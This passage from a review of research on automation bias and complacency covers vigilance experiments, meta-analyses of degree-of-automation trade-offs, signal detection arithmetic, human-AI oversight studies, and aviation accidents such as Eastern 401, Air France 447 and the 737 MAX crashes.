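The students' error rates in the flight simulator may not apply to airline pilots. The students practised for ten minutes, earned course credit, and faced no consequences for pressing the wrong button. Airline pilots have years of training and are responsible for passengers, so they may check more. Their task is also harder. The students only had to see whether a needle was in the red, but Mosier argues in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* that pilots in electronic cockpits have to work out analytically whether different pieces of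 information fit together, where pilots once relied more on intuition.

The aid in the student study also failed far more often than cockpit equipment does, on 12 events in about an hour, and the researchers had warned the students that it would be imperfect. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments compressed changes that normally take months or years into a few hours. Since a single early failure made their participants more careful for the rest of a session, pilots who have never seen a system fail could be less careful than the students were. Training and long experience with reliable equipment have opposite effects on how carefully airline crews check automation, and these experiments cannot show which effect is larger.

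## Experiments on monitoring reliable automation

Pilots who supervise reliable equipment spend nearly all their time watching for faults when none are present. Psychologists began studying this kind of work during the Second World War, when there was still little automation.

The Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before starting to miss them, so Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job. Observers spent two hours watching a blank clock face with a single pointer that moved one step each second. Twelve times in every half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps, and the observer had to press a key. Observers missed about 15% of these double jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in each half-hour after that. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

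Mackworth's observers had no automation to rely on, so excessive trust cannot explain why they got worse. Their job also differed from a pilot's, because they had nothing else to do and saw 24 signals an hour, while a cockpit computer may run for years without a fault.

### Constant and varying reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, added the two missing elements, an automatic monitor and competing work. Forty people flew a simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants had to catch themselves.

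The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were detecting far fewer of the routine's failures than those with varying reliability. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference.

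So the participants could see the failures when they had nothing else to do. The misses came from combining other work with an automatic monitor whose reliability stayed constant. Varying reliability may have helped people miss fewer failures because each period of poor performance reminded them to check. Parasuraman and colleagues called the effect complacency, but missed failures are only indirect evidence of how often someone checked.

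### Taking over from an expert system

A person who notices that the automation has failed still has to do its job. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how well people do this in a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies a specialist's rules. They varied how much of the decision-making participants did themselves, from all of it to none. The expert system then failed, and participants had to continue without it.

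Endsley and Kiris also measured situation awareness, meaning perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. When awareness had been low, people took longer to make decisions after the failure. Intermediate levels of automation, which left people part of the decision, did less harm than full automation.

Participants could hardly have lost their skills during a short experiment, so this problem is separate from the loss of practice that worried Bainbridge. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had switched from working out answers to passively receiving them. If so, a pilot who practises manual flying every week could still be slow to take over after losing track of what the aircraft has been doing for the past hour.

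### The higher the tree, the harder it falls

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a meta-analysis that three of them published with another colleague in 2014. It statistically pooled the results of 18 earlier experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The degree was higher if the automation did more at a given stage of the task or extended to later stages, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information.

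Few of the original reports gave effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and, separately, by results, treating results that did not differ significantly as ties. They calculated how closely the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical), and averaged the scores across experiments.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
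|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to improve routine work but make breakdowns worse. The researchers named this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. They found no degree of automation low enough to improve routine work without making breakdowns worse, which is evidence against the advice, drawn from Endsley and Kiris, to choose a medium level.

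The experiments disagreed more than the averages suggest. Only five of the nine experiments on breakdowns showed worse performance with more automation. In Endsley's follow-up with David Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), people with more automation had better situation awareness but reported a higher workload, both contrary to the trend. The correlations also compare only ranks, so they don't measure how much worse people performed.

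The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. The correlation with routine performance rose to 0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The researchers concluded that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. Sarter and Schroeder's finding that pilots did worst when an icing display gave wrong commands is consistent with that advice. But the −0.90 appears to be based on only two of the six experiments, both from the same research group, so exactly where the danger increases is uncertain.

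The automation in these nine experiments also failed completely, so people had to do the whole task by hand. A computer that keeps running but gives wrong advice poses a different problem, because the operator may not realise they need to take over.

### Nuclear crews in a realistic simulator

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the lumberjack effect among licensed nuclear power crews running realistic procedures in a full-plant simulator. The crews worked by hand and with three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled failures.

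Wickens and colleagues object that the experiment tested a different kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the procedure system kept working. A working aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, but that would not show how the crew would cope if the aid itself stopped or gave wrong instructions.

They also question the measure of awareness, which had crews judge which plant readings were most important at a given moment. An operator can know that a valve's position is critical without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews' own ratings suggested that more automation did leave them further out of the loop. Eight crews in each ordering of the conditions may have been too few to detect a real difference in how they handled failures, and the experiment did not measure routine performance for comparison.

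The objection about the valve is the most damaging, because the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself fails. But Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis included few professionals in realistic settings, and regard the question as open.

In a reply to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experimental data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because such systems behave in ways that nobody could deduce from simpler ones. They would rather study complex settings directly and draw design principles from them. Their argument calls for caution in applying experiments on students to airliners, and just as much caution with results from a nuclear control room.

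Other realistic studies are inconclusive. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. had experts use three levels of automation in a complex simulation, and the results supported some of the laboratory findings. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that the driving literature is mixed, although some earlier studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road when the car was partly driving itself.

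### A shared cause in attention

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, connects failures of monitoring with the errors people make when they follow automated advice. Its explanation starts from the limits of attention. People attend to steering because it cannot wait, while a gauge that a computer monitors seems safe to leave for a minute. Complacency therefore appears when people have several tasks at once.

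A decision aid can similarly draw the user's attention away from other evidence. The user may skip that evidence, or look at it without taking it in, as some of the students in Manzey's life-support experiments apparently did. On this account, complacency and automation bias share a cause, and the strength of each depends on the person, the situation and the automation.

They found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. That makes sense if most practice consists of watching the automation work correctly. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which Skitka's training and Manzey's early failure each reduced commission errors but did not eliminate them.

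The attentional account makes the testable prediction that removing the competing tasks should restore detection, as it did in the 1993 experiment. It explains strong automation bias less convincingly, because people who show this bias have already noticed the information they needed.

### When missing most faults is the best policy

It may be sensible to pay less attention to a machine that is nearly always right. Signal detection theory provides a standard for judging whether it is. The theory treats a monitor's ability to tell faults from normal operation separately from the monitor's willingness to report a fault.

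Suppose a monitor judges each case by a single quantity *x*, such as how odd a set of readings looks. In normal cases, *x* follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When there is a fault, the curve has the same spread but a higher average, *d′*. The distance between the two averages is the monitor's sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 2, the curves overlap, so some normal cases look odder than some faults.

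The monitor also needs a criterion, the amount of evidence required before reporting a fault. Theorists express it as a ratio, β: how many times more likely the evidence must be if there is a fault than if there is none. If correct decisions cost nothing, the criterion that minimises the expected cost is the odds of no fault times the ratio of the costs:

β = [P(no fault) ÷ P(fault)] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

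For the bell curves described here, the monitor should report a fault whenever *x* exceeds

*d′* ÷ 2 + ln(β) ÷ *d′*

The table applies these formulas to a monitor with a sensitivity of 2.

| Cases with a fault | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best β | Report a fault above *x* = | Faults caught | False alarms per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 84% | 79 |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 3.3 | 10% | 0.5 |
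| 1% | 99 | 1 | 1.0 | 84% | 157 |

The monitor in the second row is as perceptive as the one in the first, yet catches only one fault in ten. Its policy is the best one when faults are rare and both kinds of error are equally bad. Per 1,000 cases, it misses about nine faults and raises an average of half a false alarm, for a total of 9.5 errors. Reporting a fault whenever *x* exceeded 1 would catch 84% of the faults but produce about 159 errors, nearly all of them false alarms. Someone who never reported anything would make ten errors, so even this ideal monitor provides little benefit.

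If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, this difference in harm exactly offsets the rarity of faults. The best monitor again catches 84% of faults, but only about one alarm in 20 is real. Billings had seen pilots lose trust in warning systems because of false alarms. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Victor Riley add that this often happens because designers ignore how rare the condition is when they set the alarm's threshold. Even if the threshold correctly weighs misses against false alarms, crews can still learn to ignore the alarm.

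A low detection rate does not by itself show that someone was complacent. Nobody's life depended on the automatic monitor in the 1993 experiment, and participants may reasonably have put steering first. In the single-task condition, checking the gauges took no time from other tasks, so a sensible person would have checked them more often. The good detection in that condition fits reasonable prioritizing as well as it fits the attentional explanation.

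To distinguish the two, researchers need to count false alarms as well as misses. If people report fewer real faults and also raise fewer false alarms, they have probably become less willing to report. If they report fewer real faults but raise as many false alarms or more, they have become worse at telling faults from normal operation. Changing the penalties could help with the first problem but would do little for the second, which requires rest, clearer displays or fewer competing tasks.

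The calculation also assumes that the monitor has looked. A pilot who never reads the fuel gauges gets no evidence from them, however low the criterion, so the decision must also account for the time and attention that looking takes. Suppose, for illustration, that a fuel check takes a minute and that one check in 100,000 would reveal a leak the computer had missed. The check is worth making if missing the leak would be worse than losing 100,000 minutes of a pilot's attention, or about 70 days, which it clearly would be with an aircraft full of passengers at stake. The check might not be worth making if it took a minute away from steering around a thunderstorm, but in quiet cruise a pilot has little reason to skip it.

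### Good machines and worse teams

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes a growing body of research in which people working with AI often do worse than the AI alone. The article attributes this to how people use highly reliable systems, not to faults in the AI.

Signal detection theory can be used to estimate what happens when a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 can reverse the answers of an AI that is right in 99% of yes-or-no cases. A reviewer who treats errors as being as likely as correct answers will fix about eight of the AI's ten errors per 1,000 cases but overturn 157 correct answers, so accuracy falls from 99% to 84%. A reviewer who sets the best threshold for reversing answers, given that missed errors and wrong reversals are equally bad, fixes one error and leaves accuracy almost unchanged, and would look to an observer like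 someone who approves everything.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a mathematical model to give another explanation. People and AI systems often draw on the same information, and people who don't allow for this count it twice, an error the paper calls correlation neglect. Suppose a gauge reading makes a fault four times as likely as no fault, a probability of 80%. If the AI reaches the same conclusion from the same gauge, the probability should still be 80%. A person who treats the AI's conclusion as new evidence would multiply the odds again, to 16 to 1, and become 94% confident that there is a fault.

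In the model, a person who combined the two sources correctly would always improve on the AI by contributing information the AI lacked. With correlation neglect, where the person treats the sources as independent, a capable enough AI does better alone than either the unaided person or the person with AI help. When the information overlaps moderately, the AI has to be better than the unaided person by some margin before this happens, but when the overlap is severe, any advantage is enough.

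The paper describes automation as inevitable once AI is capable enough, but this conclusion depends on people continuing to misjudge how much their own information overlaps with the AI's. A display that separated what the AI had used from what only the operator knew might reduce this mistake. The model also compares only the accuracy of decisions, and there may be other reasons to keep a person involved.

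*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways human oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last. People can take over when the AI fails or reaches its limits, detect and correct its errors, or work with it to outperform either alone. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy fails at the third but might still prevent a disaster when the system breaks down. According to Gaube and colleagues, that requires enough situation awareness for a safe transfer of control. Participants in Endsley and Kiris's experiment lost that awareness.

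### Sending people the right cases

One remedy is to have people review only some cases. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) had a program classify a batch of cases and refer some of them to a person, who analysed them afresh and made the final decision. They assumed that people become less accurate as they receive more cases. They proved that, for a given load, the program should refer the cases where a human decision would reduce the expected cost the most.

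A first experiment measured how participants performed. A second compared a policy that used the data in each case with one that took account of human and machine abilities but ignored those data. The policy that used the data did significantly better, but participants still made errors under time pressure even though they had a decision rule to follow.

A reviewer can catch a larger share of errors when the program refers cases in which errors are more common. If errors occur in 1% of all cases but in half of those referred, the best possible reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 catches 84% of the errors in referred cases, compared with 10% when reviewing every case, even if misses and false alarms are equally bad. The reviewer also works on the case instead of approving the program's answer. However, a program may give a wrong answer with high confidence and not refer the case, so nobody checks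 it.

### Giving the task back at intervals

Another remedy is adaptive automation, in which control of a task passes between person and computer as conditions change. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, present it as a possible way to keep the benefits of automation while reducing its drawbacks. Prinzel (2003), in *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, reports that its supporters hoped it would steady workload, improve situation awareness and vigilance, and keep manual skills from fading.

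The computer should take work from pilots when they are busy, to prevent overload, and hand it back when they are not, to keep them alert and in practice. William Rouse, whose criteria Prinzel quotes, was mainly concerned with overload, and expected that the computer would often have to start the transfer of work because the operator would be too busy to ask for help.

Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested the second rule in 1996 with a task much like the one from 1993. An automatic routine monitored the engines while participants steered and managed fuel. For the first 40 minutes, everyone was poor at detecting the routine's failures. One group then monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes. In another group, only participants whose detection had fallen short did so. After the routine resumed, both groups detected significantly more of its failures than people who had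 used the automation throughout.

This is better evidence than Bainbridge had in 1983 for her advice to let operators run the plant by hand in every shift. It also fits the attentional account, since doing a task by hand for ten minutes gives people a reason to look at its display again. But the experiment was short and the automation failed often, so it doesn't show how long the benefit would last in a cockpit where the next failure might be years away, or how often pilots would need to do the task by hand to maintain it.

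The two versions of the remedy also differ in how easily an airline could use them. A fixed schedule requires only a clock, but returning the task only to pilots who are monitoring badly requires identifying those pilots, and real failures are too rare to provide that information. Prinzel describes other possible triggers, including physiological signs of mental engagement and computer models of human performance. To measure detection directly, an airline would have to plant artificial failures, as the experimenters did, and make sure that no crew mistook a real failure for a test.

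## Accident and incident reports

Airline crews rarely meet the kind of failure that experimenters introduce, but when one ends in a crash, investigators can often reconstruct it second by second. They recovered 62 kinds of measurement from the flight recorder of an airliner that crashed in 1972, and 1,300 from one that crashed in 2009. None of these shows where a pilot was looking. To identify automation bias, investigators need to know what the crew checked, and they have to infer this from what the crew said and did.

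### Eastern 401: a silent change of autopilot mode

On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 was approaching Miami when the green light that confirms the nose wheel is locked down did not come on. Both of its bulbs had burned out. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet to investigate, and the captain told the first officer to engage the autopilot. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the next six minutes in *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973).

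The autopilot was probably set to hold altitude. Pushing the control column with 15 or 20 pounds of force, depending on which of two computers was in use, would cancel that setting and leave the autopilot holding only the nose's current angle. The main autopilot lever stayed where it was. A light went out and the letters "ALT" disappeared from a panel, but no alarm sounded. The NTSB thought the captain might have leaned on the column while turning to send the flight engineer below to look at the wheel.

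One or both pilots then reduced thrust, probably to correct the airspeed, and the aircraft began to descend. The crew were busy with the light fitting, which had jammed. About a minute and a half before the crash, a half-second chime signalled that they were 250 feet off their altitude, but nobody mentioned it. Seven seconds before impact, the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude", and then asked, "We're still at two thousand, right?" The crash killed 99 people, and two more died later of their injuries.

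Automation bias describes part of what happened. The first officer's question suggests he had assumed the autopilot was holding 2,000 feet, although the altimeters showed otherwise. The NTSB wrote of "overreliance" on automatic equipment. But the captain also failed to make sure that one pilot was watching the flight while the others dealt with the light. Eastern did not allow crews to fly in the mode the autopilot had dropped into, so the pilots had little experience of it and did not know how light a push would change the aircraft's pitch.

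The air traffic controller trusted his equipment too little, whereas the pilots had missed a change in equipment that was usually right. About half a minute before the crash, his radar display correctly showed the aircraft at 900 feet. He knew that the display sometimes gave wrong altitudes for up to three sweeps, so he discounted the reading and only asked the crew how things were coming along.

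### Northwest 255: a skipped check and a dead alarm

On 16 August 1987, Northwest Flight 255 took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted. Pilots extend these surfaces from the wings' edges for more lift at low speed. The aircraft, a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, hit a light pole half a mile beyond the runway and crashed, killing 156 people. One passenger, a four-year-old girl, survived.

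According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988), the pilots never went through the taxi checklist, which included checking the flaps. They were busy on the way to the runway. Controllers had changed the runway, so the first officer had to listen to new airport information and look up whether the aircraft was light enough for the new one. The captain missed a turn, and the controller had to give them a new route.

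An alarm should have sounded when the pilots set takeoff power, but it had no electricity. According to the NTSB database, investigators traced the loss of electricity to a circuit breaker but found no malfunction in it. The pilots could have seen the position of the flaps from the cockpit, but not that the alarm was dead. Lear and Hundley reported in *Families want answers at hearing* that an official of the manufacturer testified that crews would get no signal if the breaker failed. The company had earlier issued an incorrect analysis showing that a warning light would come on.

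This was an omission error, but whether it was automation bias depends on why the pilots skipped the checklist. Billings suggested that a usually reliable alarm may have affected the crew's behaviour. But the interruptions explain the lapse just as well, and a crew can forget a checklist in an aircraft without an alarm. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how often crews skip this check with and without an alarm.

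The accident also shows the risk of relying on witnesses. Two other Northwest first officers who watched the aircraft told investigators that its flaps were extended. They may have remembered what they expected to see, as the pilots in Mosier's simulator did.

### Turkish Airlines 1951: an autothrottle with the wrong height

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed into a field about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam. Nine people died, including all three pilots. The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground with radio waves. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the left one gave a height of −8 feet during the approach, and the system treated this as valid.

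The autothrottle took its height from the left altimeter, so it switched to a mode meant for the last moments of a landing, normally below 27 feet, and cut the thrust to idle. The autopilot used the right altimeter, which was correct, so it kept following the descent path to the runway. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot raised the nose to maintain lift.

For the first 70 seconds this looked normal, because air traffic control had brought the aircraft in above the usual descent path and it needed to slow down and descend anyway. The display showed "RETARD", but the same word appears during an ordinary descent, as Dekker (2009) points out in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*. The pilots knew the left altimeter was faulty and were using the right-hand autopilot, but they could not have learned from their manuals or training that the autothrottle still depended on the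 left altimeter.

The speed then fell below the selected 144 knots. For about 24 seconds the airspeed display showed the drop, and the frame around the figure changed colour and flashed, while the crew worked through the landing checklist. Nobody reacted until the control column shook at 460 feet to warn of a stall. The first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the captain took over, and the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled them back. The throttles were fully forward nine seconds after the warning began, but the aircraft had already stalled.

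Dekker calls this an automation surprise, in which the equipment does something the crew had no reason to expect. It was also close to a mode error, since the crew acted as if the autothrottle were in its ordinary descent mode. He adds that the pilots had to notice the absence of an event, because the aircraft should have stopped slowing down at the chosen speed and did not. Automation bias still fairly describes the last 24 seconds, when the pilots left the speed to the autothrottle although the correct figure was on their displays. The Dutch Safety Board included the failure to monitor airspeed among the causes. It also noted that the airline's rules required the crew to abandon the approach, because they had not finished preparing to land by 1,000 feet.

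### Air France 447: a sudden handover

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had left the cockpit to rest. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The BEA, the French accident investigation agency, published its final report in 2012.

The system alerted the crew that the automation had disconnected, but did not indicate why. They received a stream of messages about the consequences, including the loss of some of the software limits that normally prevent a stall, but none stating that the airspeed was unreliable. The pilot at the controls rolled the aircraft from side to side while trying to level the wings, and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. BEA explains that he hardly needed to adjust the pitch, because the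 controls would have kept the aircraft nearly level even in this back-up mode.

The captain's airspeed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. By the time the airspeed displays agreed again, the aircraft had climbed towards 38,000 feet and become dangerously slow. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. It stopped when the speed readings became invalid, and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, even though that was the correct response to a stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

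Most of this was not automation bias, because the pilots knew the automation had disconnected and were trying to fly without it. They were out of the loop and lacked the skills they needed. They had practised stalls in a simulator at low altitude, knowing the warning was coming. The BEA concluded that training did not make up for the absence of manual flying at high altitude. The pilot may also have believed that this aircraft could not stall.

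The accident may have involved a commission error. The flight director's guidance disappeared and then came back, and for a time it showed nose-up commands. BEA thought the pilot had probably tried to follow them without checking whether they made sense. The airline's procedure for unreliable airspeed includes switching the flight director off, but the crew never started the procedure.

### The 737 MAX: software acting on one bad sensor

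Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. The MAX had larger engines, mounted higher and further forward on the wings (Wilson, 2020, *B737 MAX*). To make it handle similarly to earlier 737s, Boeing added software called MCAS, which lowered the nose if a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual.

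On 29 October 2018 the sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 was faulty from takeoff. The captain's control column shook, falsely warning of a stall, and his airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain used a switch to bring it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. After this had happened more than twenty times, he handed control to the first officer, who corrected less strongly. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

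Boeing then told airlines about MCAS. When the same thing happened to Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, the crew cut the power to the motor MCAS was using, as Boeing had advised. But the engines were still near takeoff power, and the aircraft was soon going too fast for the crew to raise the nose by hand. They turned the motor back on, MCAS lowered the nose again, and all 157 people on board died.

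Both crews saw that the aircraft was doing the wrong thing and fought it, so automation bias is the wrong description of either crash. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including poor teamwork in the cockpit and maintenance lapses, according to AIN's *Lion Air Crash Report Cites Failures by Boeing, FAA, and Crew* (2019). They were most critical of the design and its certification. A US House committee blamed, among other things, "faulty assumptions about pilot responses" (quoted by the law firm Stewarts, 2020). In testimony to Congress about the crashes, Mica Endsley noted that two official reviews had also cited neglect of human factors.

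Boeing had made a similar assumption about the radio altimeter. In 2004 its safety review board considered two flights on which a false height reading had put the autothrottle into landing mode, at 2,100 feet and 1,200 feet. According to the Dutch Safety Board, Boeing decided that this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warning to step in. The NZ Herald reports that Boeing has since said the Amsterdam and MAX accidents involved "fundamentally different system inputs and phases of flight". The equipment did differ, but in both cases Boeing relied on pilots to protect against a single faulty sensor and overestimated how well they would do it.

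### What incident reports add

Six crashes cannot show how common each of the five patterns is. Investigators have long suspected that such problems are widespread. In 1994 an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people, after its crew and autopilot worked against each other. The FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) concluded that the problem was not confined to one aircraft type, manufacturer, operator or region.

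Incident databases provide more cases, most of which end safely. Pilots and others voluntarily send reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which keeps them confidential so that pilots can admit mistakes they might otherwise hide. Some countries also require airlines to report certain events. Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, searched its mandatory reports from 2002 and 2003 for problems with reliance on automation, and combined the results with interviews of training staff. It called the study preliminary and said the search needed refining.

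These databases contain the number of reported events but not the number of flights on which the same thing could have happened, so they can't be used alone to calculate how often errors occur. Suppose, for illustration, that pilots have the autopilot on for 95% of their flying time, and that 90 out of 100 reported errors happen during that time. Those 90 errors wouldn't show that autopilots cause errors, because the other ten would have come from only 5% of the flying time. An hour of flying by hand would be about twice as likely to produce a reported error.

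The number of reports is also a poor guide to the number of events. Turkish Airlines pilots filed 550 safety reports in 2008, and none mentioned the radio altimeter or an unexpected "RETARD" indication. Two crews had similar problems shortly before the Amsterdam crash but did not report them because the fault did not recur on the flight home. The Dutch Safety Board found that at other airlines, too, recorded altimeter faults were several times as common as reported ones.

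A survey of Dutch pilots suggests roughly how many automation surprises are missing from incident databases. *Automation surprise* (2017) reports that pilots experienced about three surprises a year, and that fewer than 10% of the cases reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. Each pilot had a surprise serious enough to report only once every one to three years. Even if pilots reported all of these, a database would contain only about one in every three to nine surprises.

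### Accidents during the spread of automation

The crashes should be weighed against the flights that automation made safer. Billings noted that US accident rates had stayed level or fallen up to 1991. By the early 2020s, airlines worldwide had roughly one accident per million flights, and most of those accidents killed nobody. Automation isn't the only reason, because engines, weather radar, air traffic control and training also improved over the same decades.

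The evidence is stronger for ground proximity warning systems, because one specific kind of accident declined sharply after airlines installed them. Billings also cited some evidence that incidents of "controlled flight toward terrain" had replaced crashes. If so, crews were still flying toward the ground by mistake, but a machine was warning them in time. This supports the 1951 Fitts report's argument that machines should monitor people.

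General aviation (private and other non-airline flying) shows a similar mix of benefits and new risks. In November 2026 the US General Aviation Joint Safety Committee warned pilots about relying too heavily on autopilots, in a briefing summarised by Walsh (2026) in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*. In a typical year, US general aviation has about 40 accidents in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground or an obstacle, and about half are fatal. More than 75% happen in daylight, and more than half of those in good visibility.

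The committee said better cockpit technology had helped reduce these accidents, but automation had contributed to some. An autopilot can hold heading and altitude while ice builds up or the fuel tanks become unbalanced, so the pilot doesn't feel the problem developing. Some autopilots take no account of terrain. The committee advised pilots to fly by hand regularly and to know how to disconnect the autopilot quickly. Walsh does not say how many accidents involved an autopilot or how many hours pilots fly with one on, and without both numbers nobody can tell whether autopilots prevent more of these accidents than they cause.

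### Hindsight and blame

An investigator knows how the flight ended, and so knows which of the many cockpit displays mattered. Dekker warns that this tempts investigators to list what the crew should have done rather than ask why their actions made sense to them. One way to avoid this is to study crews who had the same problem and survived. The BEA studied earlier flights that had lost their airspeed readings in cruise, and found that the crews apparently never carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed and often doubted the stall warning. The Air France crew's failure to carry out the manoeuvre was therefore normal, even though it looks like an obvious mistake after the crash.

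Successful recoveries are easy to overlook because they don't lead to major investigations, so a study of crashes alone would make human supervisors seem worse than they are. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the trim motor and landed safely. However, one crew's recovery does not show that a design is safe, because another crew may fail to recover from the same fault.

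Describing an accident as "over-reliance" can also shift blame to the pilot, although other people decided how the equipment would fail and what the crew would know about it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a system they only partly controlled, which protects the technology and its makers.

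Coverage of the Detroit crash partly supports her argument. The Los Angeles Times' *Poor Pilot Procedure Ruled Cause of Crash Fatal to 156* emphasized cockpit discipline, although the NTSB had also named the alarm's failure as a contributing factor and the manufacturer had admitted that its analysis of the alarm was wrong. But the crew had skipped a required check, and the alarm existed only to catch that mistake.

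In 2020 the *New York Times* reported that the Dutch Safety Board had left most of Dekker's study of the Amsterdam crash out of its report after comments from American parties, including Boeing and the US regulator (summarised in NL Times, *U.S. pressured Dutch Safety Board to downplay tech faults*, 2020). The NTSB official who had led the American team replied that investigators often change a report after receiving comments. The Dutch Safety Board defended its inquiry and published Dekker's study in full, according to FlightGlobal's *All Safety News* (2020).

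The Dutch Safety Board said in its published report that Boeing could reasonably have realised that the altimeter problem might affect safety, and should have told airlines and pilots about it. The report differs from Dekker's study mainly in its assessment of the crew. The Board thought they were preparing to land under pressure and should have abandoned the approach, while Dekker found no persuasive evidence that they were rushed or that their teamwork had broken down. Both worked from the same recordings, and Dekker acknowledges that such data can never fully settle why people acted as they did.

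After the accident, Boeing issued advice that, in Dekker's words, told crews to mistrust the machine and "stare harder at it". He objected that one faulty altimeter could still cut the thrust. In Skitka's experiments, students who saw a constant reminder to verify did no better, which supports Dekker's doubts. The Dutch Safety Board's recommendations included a more reliable altimeter, a corrected autothrottle and an assessment of whether an audible low-speed warning would work. It also wanted airlines to have pilots regularly practise recovering from a stall, because the captain may have gone years without doing so.

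## Field studies and surveys of airline pilots

To learn how airline pilots use automation in normal work, researchers have questioned them, observed them in training and tested them in simulators.

### Early warnings from training departments

By 1980 engineers could automate many of the pilot's remaining tasks, and airlines had a strong financial reason to want this. Earl Wiener of the University of Miami and Renwick Curry of NASA wrote in *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980) that a 3% saving in fuel could have raised one large US airline's profits by 23%. They thought that designers, who could now automate nearly any function, should ask which ones they ought to automate. They suspected that cockpit automation had already passed the optimal level.

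Wiener and Curry drew on accident and incident reports, simulator studies and interviews with crews and airline managers. Some of their evidence on flying skill came from people who trained pilots. At one airline, first officers on the highly automated L-1011 were moving to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains. A training manager wrote that even good first officers showed "inactivity or complacency" after as little as eight or nine months on the L-1011, and that the airline had doubled their training time on the route. Many pilots had noticed the problem and regularly switched off the autopilot to stay in practice. These reports can't show how fast skills fade, because pilots may struggle with an unfamiliar aircraft even if their skills haven't faded. Wiener and Curry knew of no accident in which investigators had cited lost flying skill.

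They also pointed out that designers can automate control heavily without automating monitoring, or the reverse. An autopilot takes over control and leaves the pilot to monitor it, which risks boredom and loss of skill. A warning system monitors the pilot, who may still be flying by hand. The number of warnings and cautions had grown from 188 on the Boeing 707 to 455 on the later 747.

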